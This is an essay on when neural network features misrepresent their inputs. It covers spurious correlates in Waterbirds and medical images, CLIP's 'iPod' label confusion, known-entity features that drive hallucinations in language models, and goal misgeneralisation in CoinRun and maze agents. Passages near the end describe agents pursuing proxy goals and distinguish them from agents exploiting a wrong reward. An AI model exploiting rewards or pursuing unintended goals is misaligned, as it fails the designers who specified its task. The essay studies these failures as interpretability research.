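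Zero may be an unusual value for later layers to receive. An investigator can instead replace the horse feature's activation with its activation on another input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes tests of this kind. For the random pixels, the replacement could come from an ordinary photograph of an empty field. The reverse test copies the feature's activation from the random pixels into the network's processing of the field photograph. If this raises the probability of "horse", later layers respond to that activation. The reverse test is useful when several features might support the same output, since removing one of them may then change little. The usual checks on a sparse autoencoder matter even more here, because its training probably included few activations like those that random pixels produce.

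A network's default output on unfamiliar inputs can look like a sensible judgement. Kang and colleagues trained a network on photographs from ten categories to predict the reward for each possible answer. A correct category earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. Averaged over the training set, choosing any given category scores (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, so the constant solution is to decline. As the researchers made the photographs noisier, the network declined more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. Drift towards the constant solution explains this caution and doesn't require a feature for unfamiliar photographs. Training never rewarded the network for recognising that a photograph was strange, because some category always earned more than declining.

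The network that estimated age probably shows both kinds of response. When the faces were blurred, its activations shrank and its estimates moved towards the default, so there is no reason to look for a feature that misrepresents the blurred faces. Speckled noise raised both the activations and the estimated ages, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, though they did not locate a feature that does this. To test the suggestion, an investigator would look for a feature that responds to uneven texture, replace its activation on the speckled face with its activation on the clean one, and see whether the estimated age falls. If it does, the feature helps cause the error. Whether the feature also misrepresents the photograph depends on whether it represents *uneven texture*, which the speckled photograph has, or *wrinkles*, which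 the speckles only resemble.

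## Spurious correlates

If the age-estimating network did learn to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, it was because the two usually appeared together in its training photographs. Texture would then be a spurious correlate, a property that accompanied the right answer in training but need not elsewhere. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) mention a more worrying case, in which networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals included in their X-rays.

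Responses to spurious correlates are the hardest to call errors. A network that responded to the metal token lowered its loss whenever the token came with pneumonia, whereas training penalised the horse feature for firing on correctly labelled cows at night and never favoured the combinations that an attacker exploits through interference. A theory that takes a feature's function from its training history therefore seems to have to count the response to the token as correct. The same is true of responses to predictive patterns that people can't see, but a metal token is visible, so it is much easier to test what happens without it.

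### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an image set called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of the landbirds are on land. A network that used only the backgrounds would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly.

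Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet on the Waterbirds dataset. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3 percent, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations, was only 60.0 percent.

The training set included 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so training penalised the network for following the background. After one pass through the data, the network classified only 7.1 percent of the worst training group correctly, which suggests that it learned to use the background first. After full training, it classified every training image correctly, including these exceptions, but still misclassified many new images like them. Once a network classifies an image confidently, the loss for that image is close to zero and hardly changes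 the weights. The exceptions therefore stopped having much effect on the network before it had learned to ignore the background.

Suppose a feature in this network fires on all the water backgrounds and nothing else, and later layers use it only to raise the probability of "waterbird". It fires on 1,241 training images. The firing lowers the loss on the 1,057 that show a waterbird and raises it on the 184 that show a landbird. On the scoring used earlier for the horse feature, *water* has a precision of 1.00 and an average benefit of 0.70, and *waterbird* has a precision of 0.85 and an average benefit of 1.00.

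Under Dretske's strict rule and Neander's rule, the feature represents *water*, so it is right about a landbird on a lake. Under Millikan's and Shea's rules, it represents *waterbird*, because "waterbird" was the right output only when the picture contained a waterbird. The feature is then wrong about the landbird, even though responding to water usually lowered the loss during training.

Still, it is odder to say that this feature represents *waterbird* than to say that a feature that responds to outlines represents *horse*. A horse causes its own outline, so a network can detect the horse by detecting the outline, but a gull pasted into a photo of a lake has no effect on the lake. It would be more natural to say that the feature correctly represents the water and that the network relies on it too much. To decide whether that is true, we need to know whether the network also detected the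 bird.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, then froze every layer except the last, which they replaced. They trained the new layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. Because the features were frozen, this training could change only how much each one counted towards each label. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent.

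*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) repeats the experiment and reports the accuracy for each group.

| Group | Training images | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.9% | 92.6% |
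| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.5% | 95.1% |

The new last layer is a linear probe, so its success doesn't show that the original network used the information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues got better evidence by testing networks with their original last layers. They trained one network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. It scored 38.4 percent on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94 percent when they put the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5 percent. The first network must have been using features of the bird, but the background often outweighed them.

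They also found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. We should expect this if the last layer adds up evidence from two sets of features that respond to different parts of the picture.

For networks trained to name the background instead of the bird, the bird was the spurious correlate. Their worst-group accuracy was 77.4 percent on full images and 93.1 percent on backgrounds without birds. Whether the bird or the background is spurious therefore depends on which one the labels are based on.

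The new last layer could not have learned to recognise birds from the small balanced set alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues used that set to train every layer from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 35.6 percent. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds gave 88.7 percent, so many of the useful features came from ImageNet. When a network instead learned Waterbirds from random weights, retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9 to only 53.9 percent, probably mainly because the network lacked good bird features, which retraining the last layer could not supply. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds, and illustrates with composite images, that ordinary training learns the intended property only if it is much less noisy than the correlate.

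### A weight that suited the training set

The original last layer relied heavily on the background because that worked well in training. Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background. The bird feature agrees with the label on 94 percent of images, and the background feature on 95 percent. If the two classes are equally common and the features' disagreements with the label are independent, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of agreeing:

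w_bird = ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.75

w_background = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

For a landbird on water, the bird feature contributes −2.75 to the score for "waterbird" and the background feature contributes +2.94. The total of 0.19 gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.55, so the network answers wrongly even though the two features correctly represent the bird and the water.

In this simplified training set, 0.55 is also the true share of waterbirds among images that produce this combination of activations. The weights are therefore the best available for the training set, and they give worse predictions only where backgrounds are less informative. If each kind of bird were equally common on both backgrounds, the background's best weight would be ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the probability of "waterbird" would fall to 0.06. Features in real networks vary in strength, so the background determines the prediction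 in only some of these conflicts.

The retraining results fit this explanation. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer, average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, so the old weights were better for that mixture of images.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance of the images in both training and retraining, and found that retraining gave significant gains only when the second set was better balanced than the first. Some earlier work had suggested that retraining helps even when the new images are as unbalanced as the training set. Networks given a particular balance only in retraining performed much like networks trained on that balance throughout, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024),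 retraining works by sharply reducing the weights on neurons for the spurious property relative to those for the intended one.

### Whether the background feature is accurate

These experiments show that the network had good bird features, but they don't show that the background feature is accurate. If that feature represented *waterbird*, it would be wrong about every landbird on water, and reducing its weight would still improve the network's answers. We need a separate argument about what the background feature represents.

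The best evidence of what a water feature represents would come from its other uses. Backgrounds help to identify many things in ImageNet, where most pictures of butterflies, for example, also show flowers. If the feature formed during training on ImageNet and helped later layers recognise boats, fish and ducks, then *water* is the condition that explains all of these successes. Papineau reasons the same way about the feature for red patches. In that case, the feature would be accurate, and training on Waterbirds would have given it too much weight in the new "waterbird" output. If the feature instead formed during training on Waterbirds and served only that output, Millikan's and Shea's rules still imply that it is false. For networks first trained on ImageNet, the feature seems more likely to have formed during that earlier training, and an investigator could check by looking for it in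 the original network.

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) found similar behaviour in newer networks. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Google's later SigLIP 2 learn from pictures and their captions. Each turns a picture into an embedding, as other models do with words. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto random backgrounds and measured how closely the embedding of each combined picture matched the sum of the embeddings of its parts. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, against 0.66 to 0.75 for comparable networks trained without captions.

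This suggests that the embeddings keep objects and backgrounds fairly separate, but there is reason for some caution about the scores. Zaazou and Thomas note that embeddings of natural images all point in roughly similar directions, which would raise the score for any pictures. For instance, if every pair of embeddings had a similarity of 0.7, an unrelated picture would score 0.76.

Their results on Waterbirds are stronger evidence. A new last layer trained on the usual training set had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6 percent with CLIP and 67.4 percent with SigLIP 2. Training it on balanced images instead raised these figures to 91.3 and 92.2 percent. So in these networks too, much of the problem was in the last layer's weights.

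Zaazou and Thomas also developed a method that trains the whole network to give a bird the same embedding on any background. Worst-group accuracy then exceeded 90 percent even when the last layer's training set contained no exceptions, but the network became worse at recognising backgrounds. The method would suppress accurate background features as well as false ones, so its success is not evidence that the network's background features were false.

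*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three image networks, including an earlier version of SigLIP, did not appear to learn the correlation in Waterbirds, but does not explain why. An investigator should therefore confirm that a network relies on the background before asking which part of it is responsible.

### Features that respond to both properties

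Reweighting can't separate the two properties if a single feature responds to both. Le and colleagues found such neurons in networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign training images showed coloured patches stuck to the patient's skin, while none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set of images raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4 to 85.8 percent, but lowered it on benign lesions without patches from 94.3 to 77.7 percent.

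Some neurons responded only to lesions and others mainly to patches. Retraining often removed the patch neurons from the calculation, but it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from maps of where in the picture each neuron was active, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that these maps may not be fully accurate.

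After retraining, the networks did better on images with patches than on images without them, for both kinds of lesion. Balancing a dataset to remove one correlation can introduce another, which may explain this result. The researchers had to paste patches onto malignant images to create the missing group, so the new last layer could have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

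*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata et al., 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to two properties, a thing and its written name. One fires on photographs of spiders, on the word "spider" and on pictures of Spider-Man. The researchers also photographed a Granny Smith apple with and without a paper label that read "iPod". CLIP gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6 percent for the unlabelled apple and "iPod" a probability of 99.7 percent for the labelled one.

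*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes how CLIP classifies a picture. A researcher writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and CLIP turns each caption into an embedding. CLIP's answer is the category whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's embedding.

Suppose a neuron in CLIP fires on iPods, on the written word "iPod", and on an apple labelled "iPod". The neuron misrepresents the apple if its content is *there is an iPod here*, but it is correct if its content is broader, something like *an iPod, shown or named*. The neuron may instead contribute to two separate features, one for the device and one for the word. It would then have two contents, and its firing could not be judged simply correct or incorrect.

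CLIP's training supports the broad content over the first one. CLIP was trained to match pictures to their captions, and a picture of a box or poster with "iPod" written on it probably has a caption about iPods. So responding to the word would have lowered the loss for the same reason as responding to the device. A good caption for the labelled apple would mention both the apple and the word "iPod", and the neuron helps to match that caption.

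On this reading, the mistake arises when someone uses CLIP to choose from a list of categories that includes a Granny Smith and an iPod but not an apple with a label on it. The 99.7 percent figure also exaggerates the difference between the two answers. CLIP multiplies cosine similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a lead of 0.07 makes one answer about a thousand times as likely as another.

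As with the horse feature and the farm gate, a new consumer could change whether this neuron's firing counts as misrepresentation. If a shop trained a component to count iPods in photographs of its shelves, and the component came to rely on this neuron, the neuron's firing on a handwritten sign would be an error.

Joseph and colleagues found some evidence that such neurons mix separate features. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and found dictionary elements that fire on pictures containing text, whereas the neurons used for comparison responded to mixtures of unrelated things. Suppressing selected elements protected CLIP against misleading labels better than earlier defences had. This doesn't show that the dictionary divides every neuron as the network does, since even partly random dictionaries can do well at causal editing. But if an edit removes CLIP's response to the word "iPod"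 without reducing its response to an unlabelled iPod, later layers can use the two kinds of information separately, and we should ask whether each of the two features is correct. If no such edit exists, the broad content better describes what the neuron represents.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Language models can also pick up correlates from text. Harding imagines that GPT-3 interprets "she" in "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" as the patient, but interprets "he" in the same position as the doctor. One explanation is that the model represents this doctor as male, which the sentence doesn't support. Another is that it accurately represents how often texts describe doctors as men, but later layers rely too much on this when interpreting the pronoun.

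In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a real case with the same structure in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features fire on films, cities, songs and athletes the model can recall facts about, and others fire on names it can't recall facts about. Strengthening the first kind could make a chat model invent details about unknown names instead of declining to answer, and strengthening the second kind could make it decline questions about known ones.

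*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, found by tracing how its features affect one another. When someone asks the model a question, features that favour declining to answer are active by default. A name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default, and the model answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, leaves the default active, so the model declines. But when someone asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named the AlexNet paper, which he did not write. His name had activated the "known entity" features, which suppressed the default even though the model didn't have a correct answer.

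The known-entity feature is false in this case if its content is *I know the answer*, but true if its content is *this name is familiar*. On the second reading, the model's mistake is to answer based on familiarity alone. Familiar names and correct answers usually go together, because a model tends to answer more questions correctly about people whose names appear often in its training text.

Switching the feature off for the Karpathy question can't tell us which content is right. If the model then correctly declines to answer, the feature could be false, or it could be true but have too much influence, like the background feature in Waterbirds, where reducing the feature's weight improved the results. A better experiment would switch the feature off and ask the model whether it has heard of Karpathy, or what field he works in. If the model now responds as if the name were unfamiliar, other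 parts of it were using the feature as accurate information about the name. If only its decision to decline changes, the feature is more likely to have the content *I know the answer*.

A second experiment would be to leave the known-entity feature alone and look for a later feature that distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. If strengthening that feature's influence makes the model decline the question about Karpathy's papers but still answer one about his field, the model can avoid the mistake without any change to the known-entity feature. That would mean that, as with the birds, the necessary information was already in the model but had too little effect on its answer.

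Another reason to doubt that the feature always means *I know the answer* is that these models process text from left to right, so a feature's activation on a name can't depend on a question that comes afterwards. If a prompt introduces Karpathy and then asks about his papers, the feature's activation on his name will be the same as if the question had been about his field. At that point the feature can reflect whether the name is familiar, or perhaps whether the model has any facts about him, but not whether the model has the fact needed to answer the question.

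The training history supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base model, before it had learned to act as a chat assistant, yet the same features affected the chat model's refusals. They concluded that later training had repurposed an existing mechanism. They also found that the features influence the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name, so the features do more than affect refusals. Across all these uses, *this name is familiar* or *I have facts about this name* explains the successes better than *I know the answer*. But someone who considers only the later training could reasonably disagree, because during that training it was useful to suppress a refusal when the model did know the answer.

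### Breaking the correlation

The same approach works for birds, labels and names. An investigator first tests the feature on inputs where the correlate and the intended property occur separately, such as landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and records which property the feature follows. The investigator then works out which property explains why the feature's firing lowered the loss in training, considering every output the feature contributed to, and uses both findings to judge whether the feature misrepresents its input.

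| The feature follows | Its successes in training depended on | When only the correlate is present |
|---|---|---|
| The correlate | The correlate | It fires correctly, and may have too much weight |
| The correlate | The intended property | It fires falsely |
| The intended property | The intended property | It is correctly silent, and any error comes from elsewhere |
| Either property | Either property | It fires correctly, because its content is broad |

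For the second answer, the most useful training examples are the exceptions to the correlation. If later layers used a water feature for many outputs, and it helped them recognise boats and fish in pictures without waterbirds, those pictures support the first row of the table. If the feature lowered the loss only when there was a waterbird, the second row is more plausible. When the training set contains no exceptions, as in the version of Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, new inputs can show what the feature follows but not which property training selected it for. The same limit applies to an agent trained by reward in a game where the coin always lay beside the right-hand wall.

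Edits to the feature can then test whether later layers use it as the proposed content predicts. For a landbird on water, the investigator could replace the water feature's activation with its activation from a picture of the same bird on land. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls this an interchange intervention. If the network then answers "landbird", the water feature caused the mistake. To find out whether the feature was also false, the investigator should make the same edit in a task where the water matters, such as naming the background. Correcting a false feature should not make the network worse at that task. If the network now calls the lake a forest, the edit has replaced accurate information about the water with a falsehood, and the original mistake was to give that information too much weight.

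## Agents trained by reward

A classifier's label names a kind of thing in the picture, but an agent trained by reward gets only a number, often long after the action that earned it. If collecting a coin in a video game adds 10 points, the training program receives the number 10, which doesn't refer to the coin. This makes it harder to say what the agent's features represent when the coin later appears somewhere else.

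### How reward changes the weights

Many of these agents use a network with two outputs. The policy, π(a | s), is the probability of choosing action a in situation s. The value estimate, V(s), predicts the total reward still to come, usually counting later rewards a little less. Researchers call the two parts the actor and the critic. After a game, the training program adds up the reward G that followed each action and compares it with the estimate:

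δ = G − V(s)

If δ is positive, the game went better than the network predicted. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes an algorithm called REINFORCE that uses δ to change both sets of weights. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the changes are

θ ← θ + η δ ∇_θ log π(a | s)

w ← w + η δ ∇_w V(s)

where θ stands for the policy's weights, w for the value estimate's weights, and η for the step size. The gradient of log π gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the chosen action more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the algorithm's inventor, Williams, called this term the "characteristic eligibility". It determines how much of the credit or blame each weight receives.

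Averaged over many games, the changes to the policy follow the policy gradient:

∇_θ J = E[∇_θ log π(a | s) A(s, a)]

Here J is the expected total reward. The advantage A(s, a) is the average reward from taking action a in situation s minus the reward that the policy's choices usually bring there. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The δ from a single game is a rough estimate of the advantage.

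A simple example is an agent that can only go left or right. It has one feature that fires when there is a coin to its right and another that fires when there is a wall to its right. Each has an activation of 1 when it fires. The probability of going right is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the sum of the features' activations, each multiplied by its policy weight. The value estimate is the same sum with value weights instead of policy weights. The policy weights start at 0 and the value weights at 2, and the step size is 0.1.

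In the first level, the coin lies beside the wall and both features fire. The agent goes right, an action it had probability 0.5 of taking, and gets the coin for a reward of 10. The value estimate was 4, so δ is 10 − 4 = 6. The gradient of log π for each policy weight is 1 − 0.5, so each policy weight rises by 0.1 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Each value weight rises by 0.1 × 6 = 0.60. In the second level, the coin is behind the agent, so only the wall feature fires. The agent goes right again and gets no reward.

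| Weight | Start | After the first level | After the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin feature, policy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wall feature, policy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Coin feature, value | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Wall feature, value | 2.00 | 2.60 | 2.34 |

The first level strengthens both features equally. If the game had given 10 points for reaching the wall instead of the coin, the weights after that level would be the same. The two features get different credit only on the second level, where the coin and the wall are in different places.

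### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates new levels at random, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach.

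The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what the reward was for. The failures became much rarer when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

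An agent that runs right will often get the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small lead may have come from avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made it possible for the agent to walk through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the value estimate was typically highest just before it. The policy seems to have learned to go right, and the value estimate to respond to the wall. A conclusion about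 one output may therefore not apply to the other.

### Features inside the agents

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already examined a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained an agent that failed only about 1 in 200 levels, found directions in one of its layers that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and walls, and calculated how much each contributed to the value estimate. The coin was the only source of reward, so this estimate amounted to the probability of finishing the level, slightly reduced for delay.

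The network made two brief false detections. In one, it responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin, and the value estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step. In the other, it responded to the agent itself, coloured grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, as if it were a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent.

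To check that the agent used the buzzsaw feature, the researchers edited the network's weights to make it blind to what the feature detects. The agent then died from buzzsaws in 12.76 percent of levels, up from 0.37 percent, while deaths from enemies hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it died from them in 32.20 percent of levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them.

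The buzzsaw case is therefore a fairly clear misrepresentation. In training, lowering the value estimate made it more accurate when there was a buzzsaw to hit, but the crouching agent was not a buzzsaw. The only doubt is about the label, because the researchers labeled the directions by hand and called one of them "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network from this experiment. During the network's training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, it went to the cheese 71.4 percent of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was nearby.

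About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activations at the position of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move changed in 40 percent of cases. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent. So the channels affect the agent mainly, though not only, through the location of the cheese.

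Mini and colleagues set one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways.

These results make it unlikely that the agent goes to the corner because its cheese features are wrong. The channels followed the cheese when the researchers moved it, so the fault is more likely in how later layers weigh the cheese's location against the agent's tendency to go to the corner. As with the birds on the wrong background, the network has the right information but doesn't always use it. But after the edit, a channel that normally marks the cheese is active where there is no cheese. If the channel's content is *cheese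 here*, the researchers have made it misrepresent the maze.

Some agents may have no feature for the goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent learned to reach a goal that was always in the top-right corner. The tree showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which amounted to following the wall. The agent would fail to reach a goal placed elsewhere, even though no part of it would misrepresent the goal.

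### Coin, wall or reward

Suppose a feature in the CoinRun agent fires at the end wall and raises the value estimate. In a test level, the coin lies halfway along, and the feature fires at the bare wall. The feature has three plausible contents. It is wrong if it means *coin here*, but right if it means *wall here*, in which case the value estimate relies on it too much. It might also have a reward-relative content, something like *reward is here*. Under the rule the game used in training, a bare wall earns no reward, so the feature is wrong on this reading too.

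If the game rewards something other than the coin, *coin here* can be true while *the source of reward is here* is false, or the reverse. The last column below assumes that a programming error made the game reward reaching the wall.

| Content | Coin beside the wall | Bare wall, coins pay | Bare wall, walls pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coin here* | True | False | False |
| *Wall here* | True | True | True |
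| *What pays is here* | True | False | True |

The best argument for the reward-relative content is that training would have produced the same network whether the game rewarded the agent for getting the coin or for reaching the wall. The coin was always beside the wall, so if the reward came at the same moment, the weight updates would have been identical. It seems arbitrary, then, to say that the feature means *coin* in one copy and *wall* in the other. In both cases the feature helped predict reward, and *the source of reward is here* describes that without choosing between the objects.

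The argument is especially persuasive for the value estimate. Training compares V(s) with the reward that follows, so the function of this output is to predict reward correctly. Butlin also argues that reinforcement learning, unlike learning from labels, is sensitive to the instrumental value of a system's outputs. It would be odd if nothing in such a system represented that value.

A defender of *coin here* can reply that identical networks may still have different histories. In the game that rewarded collecting coins, reaching the end of the level earned a reward because the coin was there, and on Millikan's rule this helps explain the feature's success. Similarly, state Q of Dennett's coin-operated machine means something different in Panama, although the device is the same. This reply works if we count the game's reward rule as part of the training history. But we can't tell from the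 record of weight updates alone which of the two objects training selected the feature for.

### Can a feature be wrong about reward?

One objection to reward-relative content is that it makes nearly every rewarded firing correct. If the agent runs towards a yellow-brown shape in the background and bumps into a real coin behind it, the feature that responded to the shape seems to have been wrong, and the agent was lucky. But if the feature means *what gives reward is here*, it was right, because reward followed. Papineau's example of a thirsty monkey that finds water by luck suggests that lucky success should not be enough to make a content true.

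The objection is less serious for a graded prediction such as the value estimate. The background shape raised the estimate from 95 to 98 percent without improving the agent's real chance of finishing the level, so the increase was an error about reward as well as about coins. A single failure doesn't show that an estimate of 95 percent was wrong, because an agent with a 95 percent chance of success still fails one time in twenty. But an investigator can find errors about reward, even within training, by replaying many games from the same situation and comparing the estimate with how often the agent succeeds.

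A harder objection to answer is that reward-relative content only restates the success it is meant to explain. We learn very little from being told that an agent earned so much reward because its features accurately represented what earns reward. Cappelen and Dever's financial adviser gives the same kind of explanation when he says he looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances. Reward-relative content also doesn't help us predict what the agent will do in a new level. If the feature represents *wall*, we can expect it to fire at a bare wall, and if it represents *coin*, we can expect it to follow the coin. To get a prediction from *what earns reward is here*, we first have to find out what the feature responds to.

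A defender can reply that an agent needs some common measure to compare different routes to reward. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

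Suppose the agent has a feature that detects keys and a later one that combines keys and chests into an estimate of reward. The key feature correctly represents a spare key as a key, but the later feature wrongly represents it as something that will lead to reward. Describing the mistake with both contents is better than using either alone. It also answers the objection, because the key feature explains how the agent finds keys and the estimate of reward explains how it chooses between keys and chests.

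It therefore seems best to reserve reward-relative content for the value estimate and for features that combine several sources of reward. A feature that detects a particular kind of object should be taken to represent that object. In CoinRun, where the training levels never separated the coin from the wall, a feature's content may be indeterminate between the two unless we appeal to the rule that gave reward for coins. Even an indeterminate content of this kind is more informative than saying that the feature represents reward.

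### Descriptions and instructions

Another objection is that assigning the content *what pays is here* mistakes an instruction for a description. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains that descriptive content, such as "The door is open", is about how things are and can be true or false, while directive content, such as "Close the door!", is about what to do and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. If a feature in the policy has the content *go right!*, it is not false when the coin is on the left. The agent satisfies the instruction by going right, but it was a bad instruction.

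Philosophers disagree in a similar way about pleasure and pain. Carruthers (2023) compares the view that they represent how good or bad something is with the view that they are commands, such as "more of this!" or "less of this!". The value estimate fits the first view because it can be too high or too low, while the policy fits the second more easily. The agent that walked through the wall had both a value estimate and a policy, and the two conflicted.

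Millikan allows a single state to have both descriptive and directive content. Artiga discusses Millikan's example of a hen that calls when it finds food in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. The call means that there is food at a certain place and directs the chicks to go there and eat. Millikan's usual rule gives the descriptive content, and the directive content is the effect that the call has the function of producing.

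By these definitions, the maze agent's cheese channels could mean both *cheese here* and *go here!* When Mini and colleagues set an activation to +5.5, the agent went to an empty square. The edit caused a misrepresentation if we read the activation as a description, but it successfully gave the agent a new destination if we read it as an instruction.

Artiga argues that this approach attributes directive content too freely. On Millikan's theory, every representation helps its consumer by getting the consumer to do something. If having the function of producing an effect is enough for directive content, every representation must have directive content, including those that seem purely descriptive. Every useful feature in a network changes what later layers do, so on this approach every feature of that kind would be partly an instruction.

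Ward proposes a stricter test that avoids this result. A state has directive content only if it can help bring about an outcome through different kinds of behaviour. A spinal nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger, because it always leads to the same behaviour. A feature that simply raises the probability of pressing "right" is also a trigger, so it has no directive content. If it does nothing else, it also has no descriptive content that could be wrong.

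The cheese channels do better on Ward's test, because the same edit can make the agent go up, down, left or right depending on where the agent and the walls are. The agent also often goes to nearby cheese but passes by distant cheese, so the cheese's location seems to be one of several factors that later layers use to choose a move. This is easier to explain if the channels describe where the cheese is than if they only give instructions. An investigator could test this further by checking whether editing the channels also changes the value estimate.

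Probes can help distinguish a false description of the surroundings from a bad choice of destination. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses them to extract a language model's plans and its map of its surroundings during a navigation task. Researchers can then judge a move by the model's map as well as by the real one. A move that makes sense on the model's map but not on the real one suggests that the model's map is wrong. If the move makes sense on neither, something other than the map is probably at fault.

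### When the reward is wrong and when it is ambiguous

CoinRun's reward was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin, which was what the designers wanted. The fault was in the training levels, where the coin was always at the end of the level. If the game had rewarded the agent for reaching the wall instead, the reward itself would have been wrong. Both faults can occur together.

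Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing wrong rewards from misgeneralisation by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. An agent that exploits a wrong reward scores well, while one that has misgeneralised scores poorly. The agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, so the reward was ambiguous in training but not wrong. For a feature, a wrong reward is like the wrong labels on the cows at night, so the mistake is the designers' rather than the feature's. An ambiguous reward does not settle what the feature was supposed to detect.

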